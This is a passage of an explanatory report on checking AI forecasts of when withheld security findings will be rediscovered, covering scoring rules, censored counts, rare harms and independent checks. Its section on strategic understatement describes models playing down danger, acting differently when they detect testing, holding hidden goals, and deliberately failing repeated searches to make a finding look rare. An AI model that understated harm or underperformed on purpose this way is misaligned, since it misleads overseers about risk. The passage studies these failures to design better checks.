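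High scores on such tests can be misleading if the forecasts are vague. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read the recent papers on a topic and proposed five ideas. An idea succeeded if later papers took it up within about four months. GPT-4.1 had at least one success in 76% of the 624 rounds when it worked from a summary of the literature. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 95%. But reviewers who didn't know the outcomes judged Qwen2.5's ideas to be broader, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of its lead came from that. A rediscovery forecast has the same weakness if it defines "the same finding" loosely.

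Training can improve this kind of foresight. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained small models on AI papers from 2024 and compared their research proposals with papers from 2025. Similarity to the later papers rose by up to 10.6%. But the method rewards resemblance to later work, and the proposals don't include dates or probabilities.

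### General forecasting in 2026

The best AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about world events. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from data series such as prices and temperatures. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

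Results from a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

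These results only partly carry over to withheld findings. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of the resolved questions covered short periods and came from data series with long histories. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament also had short horizons, as all 297 scored questions were about events that would be settled by May.

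Another problem is that models can copy the market. Good Judgment cites an analysis in which GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the market's price for 26 of 122 questions when it was shown that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants in August and found none that beat the price they received, after allowing for the number of entrants, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

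A secret finding has no market price, and the predictor can't search the news for it, though it can look up who is working on related research and which models are due for release. A test without outside information may therefore be more relevant. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) put prediction-market questions to six models with no internet access. On events after their training data ended, even the strongest model barely beat a forecaster who always gave the average frequency of "yes". Stronger models were not reliably better, and the type of event mattered more than the choice of model.

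### Scoring a forecast fairly

To check whether its own predictor is calibrated, a laboratory has to score it, and the scoring rule affects what the predictor has an incentive to report. A *proper* scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecast that matches the forecaster's actual estimate. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is proper, and lower scores are better. If the true chance of rediscovery within six months is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Lowering the forecast to 10% to make secrecy look better raises the expected score to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.

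The share of forecasts that were "right" is not a strictly proper score. If anything below 50% counts as "no", forecasts of 10% and 45% earn the same credit, and nothing discourages the predictor from exaggerating. CUSP's date score has a similar limitation because it judges a single month. A predictor that thinks a rediscovery could come next month or in five years cannot express that in one date. It is better to ask for the probability that someone else reaches the finding within 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Each answer can then get its own Brier score when its deadline passes, the first after three months.

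### Forty withheld findings

Most findings will still be secret when the laboratory first checks its record. Their rediscovery times are censored, and handling them badly can reverse the result. Suppose a laboratory withholds 40 findings on the same day, and the predictor gives each a median rediscovery time of 24 months. If the rate of rediscovery is constant, each finding has a 1 − 2^(−6/24), or 16%, chance of being rediscovered within six months, so about 6 of the 40 should be rediscovered by then. If 14 were, that would suggest the forecast times were too long.

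If the forecasts were right and the findings independent, the chance of 14 or more rediscoveries would be about 1 in 400. The new estimate of the monthly rediscovery rate is the number of rediscoveries divided by the total time the findings spent secret. If the 14 rediscovered findings stayed secret for three months on average, they contributed 42 months, and the other 26 contributed six months each, or 156, for a total of 198. That gives a rate of 14 / 198 = 0.071 a month and a median time to rediscovery of ln 2 / 0.071, or about 10 months.

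A scoring rule can also use the findings that are still secret. The score for a rediscovered finding is the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the month of rediscovery. For one that is still secret, it is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the finding staying secret this long. The total scores for all 40 findings show that the observations are about 70 times as probable under a median of 10 months as under a median of 24.

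Scoring only the 14 rediscovered findings would be a mistake. They lasted three months on average against a forecast of 24, an apparent error of 21 months. But even if the forecast had been exactly right, about six findings would have been rediscovered early, also after about three months, and scoring only those would have shown the same error. CUSP's dates have this problem because CUSP includes only advances that happened.

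Early counts are a weak guide to the median, as the table shows for a steady rate.

| Rediscovered within six months, out of 40 | Estimated median | Range that fits the count (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 months | 18 months to over 20 years |
| 6 | 26 months | 12 months to 6 years |
| 10 | 14 months | 8 to 31 months |
| 14 | 10 months | 6 to 18 months |

If 14 findings have been rediscovered after six months, the laboratory can be fairly sure that the forecast median of 24 months was too long. Six rediscoveries would match the forecast, but this would be weak evidence that it was accurate, because the true median could still be as short as one year or as long as six years.

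The estimate of 10 months assumes a steady rate of rediscovery, but software records suggest that people find easy flaws first. The 14 early rediscoveries could therefore mean that 14 of the findings were easy and the other 26 are very hard. If those 26 have the old rate of 0.0049 a month, it will take about four and a half years for half of the 40 to become public. The early count would still show that the six-month forecasts were badly wrong, but the 10-month estimate would be wrong too. The findings may also not be independent. If most of the 14 came to light in the week after a new public model appeared, the laboratory has effectively observed one event, and the odds of 1 in 400 greatly exaggerate the evidence against the predictor. Plotting rediscoveries by month, beside the dates of model releases, would show which explanation fits.

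Publishing secret findings can also distort the record. If the laboratory publishes the findings it thinks others are about to reach, those findings leave the count before anyone rediscovers them, and the ones that remain make secrecy look safer. The usual formulas assume that the reason an observation ended is unrelated to how soon rediscovery would have come. The laboratory should at least record why it ended each period of secrecy.

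Like RAND's count, the laboratory's record leaves out rediscoveries that nobody announces. This is the largest gap, and statistics can't repair it. Suppose outsiders announce only half of their rediscoveries. Six known cases among 40 would then mean about 12 real ones, and the true median would be about 12 months even though the record appears to confirm the forecast of 24. Attackers' discoveries matter most here, and they are the least likely to appear in the data. Attacks on a software flaw sometimes leave traces that later reveal the discovery, but someone who reads messages by exploiting a weakness in a cipher may leave none.

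A predictor that matches the visible record perfectly will still tend to underestimate the danger, because some rediscoveries are never made public. A laboratory could ask the predictor for the chance of a public rediscovery separately from the chance of any rediscovery, since only the first can be scored. Readers could then see which part of the forecast rests on evidence.

### Harms too rare to count

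Harm forecasts have few events to calibrate against, because serious harms are rare. Suppose a laboratory has released 300 findings that its predictor judged safe, and none led to the harm in question. If the true chance of harm per release were 1%, a run of 300 without any would happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300). So the record rules out rates much above 1%, but not lower ones. In general, if no events occur in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

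| True chance of harm per release | Chance of seeing no harm in 300 releases |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |

A predictor that forecast a 0.01% chance of harm for each of the 300 releases would appear accurate even if the true chance were 0.1%. That tenfold error is larger than the guardrail threshold in the earlier examples. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 similar releases without harm.

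The choice of scoring rule helps only a little. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.00990, almost the same as the 0.00998 for a forecast of 0.1%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two forecasts better, at 0.056 and 0.070, because it heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that then occurs. But that penalty comes only once the harm has occurred, and the laboratory wants to avoid waiting for that.

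A laboratory can score forecasts of the steps before the harm. It can check whether someone publishes working attack code within 30 days, how many affected organisations install the repair, and whether sensors record an attempted attack, because these events are common enough to count. EPSS has a good record because it forecasts an event of this kind. Good scores on the steps don't guarantee a good forecast of the harm, though. If a predictor underestimates each of four steps by a fifth, the product of its estimates is 59% too low (0.8^4 = 0.41), and none of the four errors would stand out in a small sample.

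New findings may also differ from the cases in the record. A laboratory that has forecast well on 500 software memory errors has almost no evidence of how well it would forecast for a new attack on a cipher. In CUSP, the average date score was 0.46 for AI advances and 0.19 for chemistry, so accuracy in one field is weak evidence of accuracy in another. The findings for which a laboratory most needs a forecast will often be the first of their kind, so choosing which past cases to compare them with is a matter of judgement. Reporting the forecast under two or three plausible comparison groups would at least show how much it depends on that choice.

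### Correcting a known bias

A laboratory with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can use it to adjust new forecasts. In the example of the 40 findings, the observed rediscovery rate was about 2.5 times the forecast rate, so the laboratory could multiply the predictor's next rediscovery rates by 2.5. A forecast median of 24 months would become about 10 months, and one of 12 months about 5. If the errors stay the same, the adjusted forecasts will be calibrated on average.

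Multiplying all the rates by 2.5 doesn't change their order, so the adjustment can't help the predictor separate easy flaws from hard ones if it couldn't before. Forecasts may carry little information once they are calibrated. On CUSP's yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 was 70% confident and right half the time. Replacing its 70% with 50% would calibrate its forecasts, but the laboratory would learn nothing from them.

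A correction also applies only to the model and conditions it came from. In CUSP, GPT-4o's forecasts were 26 months late and GPT-5.4's were 6.5 months late, so subtracting GPT-4o's error from GPT-5.4's dates would have made them about 20 months too early. Laboratories replace their models every few months, often before anyone has had time to rediscover the findings that the previous model assessed. Correcting by CUSP's figures is also risky because an unknown part of the lateness comes from how the test selected its advances.

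The world changes as well as the model, so a factor of 2.5 that a laboratory measured in a quiet half-year will be too small once a comparable open-weight model comes out. It would be safer to keep the correction for the present rate separate from the forecast of when that rate will jump, and to score the two against different events. Model releases are public and frequent, so the forecast of the jump can build up a record fairly quickly. The date of the jump may be the easiest to calibrate of all the dates that matter to rediscovery, since CUSP's models also dated advances best in AI.

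## Why the finder's own estimate is not independent, and what can check it

A record of scored forecasts takes months to build, and for a new kind of finding there is none. Until then, the laboratory mostly has the word of the model that made the finding. Critics call this circular, and they can mean any of three faults:

- *Shared error*: one gap in the model's knowledge spoils both the finding and the estimate of its danger.
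- *Distorted perspective*: the model misjudges how hard the finding is for others, because it already has the answer or because it learned what is hard from the history of human science.
- *Strategic understatement*: the model plays down the danger because doing so serves some goal.

A check that catches one fault can miss another. For example, asking the same model again might correct a slip in its reasoning, but a model that lied the first time would repeat the lie.

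### Shared error

A model might read the hospitals' file-transfer program, find a flaw, and wrongly conclude that only logged-in users can reach it. It would then describe the flaw as minor and forecast little harm. The two would agree because the same misreading produced both, so the forecast would not confirm the description. If the model misdescribes 5% of its findings and misjudges the danger of 5%, both mistakes occur together in 0.25% of findings when they are unrelated, but in 5%, or 20 times as often, when the same misreadings cause both.

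It is still reasonable to put both questions to one model, because the answers have to fit together:

P(harm) = P(finding is right) × P(harm | right) + P(finding is wrong) × P(harm | wrong)

If a finding has a 90% chance of being right, and the chance of harm is 10% if it is right and 1% if it is wrong, the total chance of harm is 9.1%. This calculation makes sense only if every number describes the same finding. If the 10% came from a second model that assumed an attack a hundred times as expensive, the total would not describe any real situation. A model that answers every question from one set of weighted theories avoids this mismatch.

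But consistent answers can all rest on the same false belief, and more questions to the same model may never expose it, so the evidence has to come from outside the model. A laboratory could separate facts from claims in a model's report on its own finding, as Bengio and colleagues do with the predictor's training data. For example, the statement that a program crashes on a certain file counts as a fact once someone has run the program on that file, while the statement that few criminals would bother with the flaw is still a claim.

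Running the program catches most errors in a software finding. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by an earlier Claude model, and all 112 were real. They credit tools that detect memory errors while a program runs. No tool can test a claim about criminals this way, so shared error mainly affects the estimate of harm.

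### Distorted perspective

In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's researchers had run the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and the run that found the flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues note that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed.

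A forecaster who already knows the flaw might estimate that rediscovering it costs $50, which could be 400 times too low for someone who has to search for it. Starting from human history would lead to the opposite error, overestimating how hard the flaw is to find. Nobody had reported it in 27 years, so if the rediscovery rate was steady, it was probably at most about 11% a year, which implies a median wait of at least six years. Yet anyone with the same model and $20,000 would have had a fair chance of finding the flaw in a single campaign.

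These two distortions bias the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Language models tend to date scientific advances too late, which suggests that the distortion from human history is stronger, though the models in those tests hadn't made the advances themselves.

A laboratory can check the estimate by asking a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the finding, whereas a person can't forget an answer. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe keeps no memory between questions, so each answer depends only on what the question contains. The laboratory can ask for the chance of rediscovery once with the finding included and once without it. If the answers are 60% and 15%, at least one is badly wrong.

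The comparison doesn't show which one. The fresh copy doesn't know how hard the finding is, and the laboratory can ask it only a broad question, such as whether anyone will report a serious flaw in OpenBSD's network code by June, because naming the faulty function would give away most of the answer. The fresh copy also learned from the same human history as the first, so this method removes hindsight but not the other distortion. Measuring how often a search succeeds is a better remedy for both distortions.

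### Strategic understatement

A language model could learn to reassure human raters because they reward its answers. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour.

The Scientist AI design is meant to remove the motive, since a predictor that talked a laboratory into publishing something dangerous would gain nothing from it in training. That leaves accidents. Training passes through many imperfect predictors, and one of them might happen to understate harm in just the way that lets a disaster through. The central theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance of this:

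P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that withholds every answer.
- The *loss* of a predictor measures how far its answers are from the ideal ones. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands of similar loss.
- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are still random.
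- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band.

Every trained predictor falls into some band. In each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times its starting share, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over the bands can't exceed that limit, which proves the theorem. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If R_shell is one in a thousand, the limit is 100%, so the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

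Both factors therefore need to be small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by coincidence. They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider would take many errors that fit together. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that fails on 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If each error occurs in 1% of predictors and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring together is 10^−20,000. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, because the theorem doesn't assume independence.

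The paper's appendix gives a more careful version. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for each question the predictor could answer. It assumes that 1% of the directions matter to the harm, and that a predictor is dangerous if at least 2% of its squared error lies along them. If the arrow points in a random direction, the probability that the predictor is dangerous is at most exp(−0.00196 × d), where d is the number of directions. With a million directions, this bound is below 10^−849. With 100 directions, the bound is 82%, which is too high to rule out a dangerous predictor.

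The argument is weak for disclosure decisions because it covers harms that need many errors or very large ones, while the decision on one finding can depend on one or two estimates. In the chatbot example, a single error has a probability of 1%. A laboratory that sees an estimate of 0.1% when the right answer is 5% may publish the same day, even if the predictor's other estimates are accurate. The theorem is therefore better evidence against a long campaign of understatement across hundreds of findings than against one badly understated finding.

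The argument also leaves several objections open:

- Nobody can compute either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.
- Dangerous predictors are rare only if understating harm costs something in training. If the loss barely changes when the harm forecasts are wrong, predictors with bad harm forecasts can be common among those that otherwise do well. The paper therefore requires that a minimum share of training questions concern harm.
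- A network could develop a hidden goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either show up in the explanations the predictor gives or cause the coordinated errors that the theorem makes unlikely. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words.
- Someone could choose the training data or the starting assumptions so that even ideal reasoning would lead to harm. The argument assumes that nobody has.

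No current language model meets the theorem's conditions. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, so a laboratory can't rely on the theorem when it asks Claude or GPT about its own finding.

A laboratory could also break the conditions by accident, by trying several versions of its predictor and keeping the one whose disclosures turned out best. That would be selecting for effects in the world, which the design forbids. The laboratory may still add the observed rediscovery dates to the training data for a later run, where they count as ordinary evidence.

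### How well models rate their own findings

Anthropic has published some evidence on how well a model rates the flaws it finds. According to Carlini and colleagues, security contractors who reviewed 198 reports by Claude Mythos Preview gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic estimated from this that it had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. In *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, Tom's Hardware criticised the company for drawing that conclusion from 198 reviews.

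With 198 reviews, the true agreement is between about 84% and 93%, so the sample's size is a smaller problem than how it was chosen. Anthropic sends its contractors the flaws that look most severe, after another copy of the model has filtered out those it rated unimportant. The contractors could therefore catch the model overstating a flaw's severity, but they would rarely see a flaw it had wrongly rated as minor, which is the worse mistake for disclosure. Agreement is also easy to reach when most of the flaws deserve the same rating, and if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, it may have influenced them.

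The flaws are mostly real. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 they had reviewed, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, which also covers other Claude models, lists 6,009 of 6,376 as confirmed on 2 November, or 94.2%.

But the number of findings that no outside firm has reviewed grew from 21,119 to 31,590 between those dates. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to the software's maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings. The dashboard can show severity ratings from Claude, the reviewing firm and the maintainer, so outsiders could measure agreement on many more than 198 cases.

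To find out how often a model understates severity, a laboratory would have to send reviewers a random sample of the flaws that the model rated low. If they found no severe flaws in a sample of 100, the true share could still be as high as 3%, which would be 600 severe flaws among 20,000 rated low.

A test on Windows suggests that such mistakes do happen. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, built an automatic judge from a language model and tested it on 30 published flaws whose severity Microsoft had classified. Three versions of the judge gave 810 answers, of which 763 (94%) matched Microsoft's class. The other 47 all understated the severity, classifying a flaw that gives an attacker greater control of the machine as one that would only leak information.

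Being able to examine the program's code didn't reduce errors. The version with this access read about 49 times as much text per question and made 20 errors in 270 answers, against 13 for the version built on the same model without it. In its additional errors, it found too little evidence of the more serious effect and chose the milder one.

A model might also favour its own work when it grades. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, the judge was GPT-6 Sol, which also found the most flaws. About 6% of GPT-6 Sol's reports and 5% of Claude Opus 5's were rejected in the final verdicts, so there is no sign of favouritism. But the judge had little opportunity to show any, because 57 of the 58 rejections across all models were for missing files, failed builds or crashes that never appeared, and the other was for an explanation that didn't match the crash. An uplift forecast can't be checked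 by replaying a crash, so this result is little evidence of how fairly a model would judge the danger of its own finding.

### Why asking again adds little

A laboratory could ask the model for the same forecast five times and average the answers. How much this helps depends on how far the errors overlap. Let s² be the variance of the error in one answer, and r the correlation between the errors in any two. The variance of the error in an average of n answers is then:

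s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Each error has a part that all the answers share, with variance r × s², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging n answers divides the second variance by n and leaves the first unchanged. The table shows how much of the original variance remains.

| Correlation between errors | 5 answers | 20 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
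| 0.3 | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 80% |

If repeated answers have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five of them reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent answers would, and averaging more can never remove more than a fifth of it. The answers may also agree closely, which makes the average look more reliable than it is.

In the Windows study, Kim and colleagues had the judge rate the severity of each of the 30 flaws in three separate rounds. It gave each flaw the same rating every time, but one of those ratings was wrong. The judge would still have scored 100% on a test of consistency alone.

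The formula also assumes that the errors average to zero. If the model dates every advance six months late, the average of a thousand answers will still be six months late. New answers help only if they are produced without something the earlier answers had in common, such as knowledge of the finding, the same background documents or the same model.

### Repeating the search without the answer

A laboratory can measure how hard the finding was rather than ask the model. It repeats the search with fresh copies that have never seen the finding and counts how many reach it. Suppose 3 of 200 runs do, or 1.5%. If outsiders carry out 50 comparable runs a month, the rediscovery rate is 50 × 0.015 = 0.75 a month. The median rediscovery time is then ln 2 / 0.75, or 0.92 months, so there is about an even chance that others reach the finding within four weeks.

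With only three hits, the estimate is rough. The true success rate could be between about 0.3% and 4.3%, which gives a median rediscovery time of ten days to four and a half months. Even so, if the figure of 50 runs is about right, the result would rule out a plan that relied on a year of secrecy.

A search with no hits is less reassuring than it seems. If all 200 runs miss, the success rate per run could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit is 3/n for n runs without a hit). The median rediscovery time could then be as short as 0.92 months, the same figure that three hits gave. If outsiders make 50 runs a month, the laboratory would need about 2,600 runs without a hit to support a median of at least 12 months. At the price of the OpenBSD search, those runs would cost up to $52,000, which is little for a laboratory holding a finding that could do serious damage.

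The number of outside runs is usually a guess, and the estimated rediscovery time shortens in proportion as that number rises. At 500 runs a month, the median in the example falls to three days. The repeated search must also begin where an outsider would. In the procedure Carlini and colleagues describe, the model first ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain flaws, and each run then examines a different file. A repeat that went straight to the faulty file would find the flaw too often and make the estimated rediscovery time too short.

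This experiment removes hindsight and doesn't depend on the model's opinion about what is hard. But it measures only how often this model succeeds, and outsiders may use other models. The model could also fail on purpose to make its finding look rare.

### Other models and later fixes

Having other models repeat the search at least partly addresses both problems. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six flaws that Anthropic had linked to Mythos Preview, including the one in OpenBSD. They told each model which file or files to read but not what was wrong, cut off its internet access, and gave it three attempts at each flaw.

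| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (login to network services) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (JPEG-XS video) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Each of the other four, including OpenBSD | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All six | 5 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

GPT-5.5's average success rate was 28%, but it found one of the six flaws in all three runs, another in two, and the other four in none. A laboratory with a finding like the FreeBSD flaw should expect others to find it soon, which the average would not show. The four flaws GPT-5.5 never found are harder to interpret, because three misses are consistent with any success rate up to 63%. David and Gervais's version identifier for Claude Opus 4.7 also contains a date in May 2025, so the runs labeled Opus 4.7 may have used an older model.

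The models rarely reported nothing. They usually settled early on some other plausible flaw in the same file. A second model that checked the reports sometimes confirmed the wrong flaw or rejected something close to the right one, so David and Gervais compared every report with the public repair by hand. A laboratory that let a model decide whether two findings were the same could overcount or undercount rediscoveries. GPT-5.5 also found one of the six flaws while searching for another in the same file, and a count limited to the assigned flaw would have excluded it.

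The Windows study by Kim and colleagues adds a test against later events. They had seven models search 12 components of the December 2025 version of Windows. The models had no hints or internet access, and for each flaw they had to write a program that crashed the system. Together they found 248 flaws, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. Kim and colleagues then ran the programs on the September 2026 version to see which still worked.

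The table shows what Microsoft's updates had stopped in the nine months between. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a steady rate.

| Flaws by severity | Found | Stopped by September | Median time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could let an attacker take control or gain privileges | 64 | 54 (84%) | 3.4 months |
| Could leak information or crash the system | 184 | 84 (46%) | 10 months |
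| All | 248 | 138 (56%) | 7.7 months |

Many of these fixes presumably followed a report by someone else, so the times roughly approximate rediscovery times. Microsoft probably repairs severe flaws first, which would shorten their times, and it may already know about a minor flaw that still works. Flaws that several models found count more than once, which gives easy ones extra weight. Some updates stopped a crash program without repairing the flaw. The models could also have learned of some repairs in training, though Kim and colleagues count 27 possible cases among the 248.

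A model could search an old version of a program and forecast, for each flaw it finds, the chance that a fix came within nine months. Researchers could score the forecasts immediately against later updates, provided the model's training data ended before those updates came out. Kim and colleagues identified 228 repaired flaws in the updates they studied, and 171 of the repairs came out between July and September 2026, after the training cutoff of every model with a published cutoff. Kim and colleagues didn't ask for such forecasts, and Anthropic's agreement figures concern severity, so neither result measures how well a model can predict when its own finding will be rediscovered.

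The study also shows how much a repeated search can miss. The models' findings matched only 58 of the 228 repaired flaws, so a laboratory that relied on models alone would have missed most of what other people found. After Kim and colleagues merged duplicates, 70 of the flaws the models found still worked in September, and only 16 of these had been found by more than one model. For 77 of the 110 findings that still worked (again counted once per model), another model had already examined the faulty function without reporting a flaw there.

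Searches by the same model also differ a good deal. GPT-6 Sol searched all 12 components in 11 runs with various analysis tools and found 125 different flaws that still worked in September. On average, each flaw appeared in 2.6 of the 11 runs. A single repeat that misses a finding is therefore weak evidence that the finding is rare, even when the same model runs both searches.

Microsoft's fixes show what defenders found. The closest evidence about attackers is how often they were already using a flaw when the software's maker published it. Mosk found that this became about 70% less likely at firms with early access to Mythos Preview, relative to Chinese firms, and about 60% less likely relative to other large firms. It fell because the early-access firms published many more flaws that attackers weren't using. This is consistent with the model mostly finding flaws that attackers had not yet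 found, though these records would miss secret use.

### Forecasters with different errors

Uplift cannot be checked by anything like a repeated search, because nobody can rerun the behaviour of criminals. The laboratory therefore needs forecasters whose errors differ from the model's. If one model answer and one human answer have errors of the same size with a correlation of 0.3, their average has 65% of the error variance of a single answer. Averaging unlimited answers from one model, with errors correlated at 0.8, only reduces the variance to 80%. In this case, adding one person who reasons differently reduces the error more than adding a thousand repeats, even if that person is no more accurate than the model.

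A second model from another company may not be different enough to serve as an independent check. When Kim and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, only one majority verdict differed across all the tests with known answers. Whenever either model misjudged severity, it rated it too low. Two models trained on much the same text may understate the same dangers, and their agreement would then look like independent support.

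Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they start from the model's report. A laboratory can ask them to write down their own estimates before they see the model's, and give some of them only the raw evidence, such as the crash and the code, so that the model's interpretation of the flaw doesn't steer them. If their estimates differ widely from the model's, the laboratory learns which assumption to examine.

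Human review is the scarcest of these checks, so it should go where models do worst. In the main comparison of the Windows study, human reviewers overturned only one of the judge's 277 decisions to accept a report. They corrected 10 of its 334 verdicts there and 54 of 892 in a second experiment, and nearly all the corrections concerned severity or whether two reports described the same flaw. These two judgements matter most for forecasts of uplift and rediscovery. Reviewers can spend much less time on whether a flaw is real, because replaying a crash can settle that.

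All of these checks work better if nobody can adjust the forecasts afterwards. For each finding it plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. The hash reveals nothing about the finding, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute it and confirm that it matches. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, its hash stays on the list. A laboratory could add its forecasts of uplift and rediscovery time to the details before computing the hash. When the finding became public, outsiders could confirm that the forecast came before the outcome, and a missing forecast would be easy to notice.

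## When the forecast changes the outcome

Outsiders who read a rediscovery forecast may reach the finding sooner because of it. If a laboratory announces that it has found a serious flaw in a widely used web server and expects others to find it within a year, more people will have a reason to examine that server. Each of them is also more likely to look in the right place, so the rediscovery rate rises. The laboratory can avoid this by publishing a hash of the forecast, which commits it to the forecast without revealing it.

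Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank judges that a loan applicant may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly change where people drive.

Rediscovery forecasts are a clear case because searchers often mainly need to know where to look. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $20,000, about the price of the OpenBSD search. If one program in 100 has a flaw that the model can find, searchers spend $2 million per flaw on average. An announcement that raises the chance to one in two for a named program cuts the average to $40,000.

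Revealing how much effort a finding took can also affect how soon others rediscover it. When Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in July 2026, outsiders also learned that the model had needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No production system used HAWK, so the figure helped no attacker. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI in December gave no such details but still narrowed the search by placing the weaknesses in mathematics that the post-quantum standards do not share. A cryptographer looking for them could therefore set aside programming errors and the newest algorithms.

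### A forecast that has to allow for itself

Suppose the chance of rediscovery within a year is 20% if the laboratory announces nothing, and 0.2 + 0.6q if it announces a forecast of q. Announcing 20% would be a mistake, because the announcement itself raises the chance to 32%. If the laboratory corrects its forecast to 32%, the chance rises again, to 39%. An announced forecast comes true only if

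q = 0.2 + 0.6q, which gives 0.4q = 0.2 and q = 0.5

The only self-consistent public forecast is therefore 50%, while a private forecast should stay at 20%. Both are correct because searchers read the public forecast but not the private one.

Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor *performatively stable* if it remains the best one for the outcomes its own use produces. They prove that repeated corrections lead to a stable point if the measure of error is well behaved and outcomes don't react too strongly to the predictions. Here each correction closes 40% of the remaining gap to the balance point of 50%. If raising the forecast by one point raised rediscovery by more than one point, the corrections would move the forecast away from the balance point.

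The self-consistent forecast depends heavily on how strongly searchers react. If the 0.6 were 0.4, the forecast would be 33%, and if it were 0.7, it would be 67%. The formula also assumes that announcing the finding affects the outcome only through the forecast number. If the announcement itself added ten points, with the 0.6 unchanged, the self-consistent forecast would be 75%.

Being self-consistent doesn't make a forecast score well. The table gives the expected Brier score, where lower is better, for several announced forecasts.

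| Forecast announced | Chance of rediscovery that results | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The only forecast that comes true has the worst score, because it leads to the least predictable outcome. Announcing 100% scores better, although it is wrong by 20 points, and it quadruples the chance of rediscovery. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example in which methods that search for a stable point settle on the one with the largest error. A laboratory that rewarded its predictor for the scores of its public forecasts would push it towards announcements that make the world easier to predict. This is a reason for the rule by Bengio and colleagues that the effects of an answer must never feed back into training as a reward.

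### When two forecasts confirm themselves

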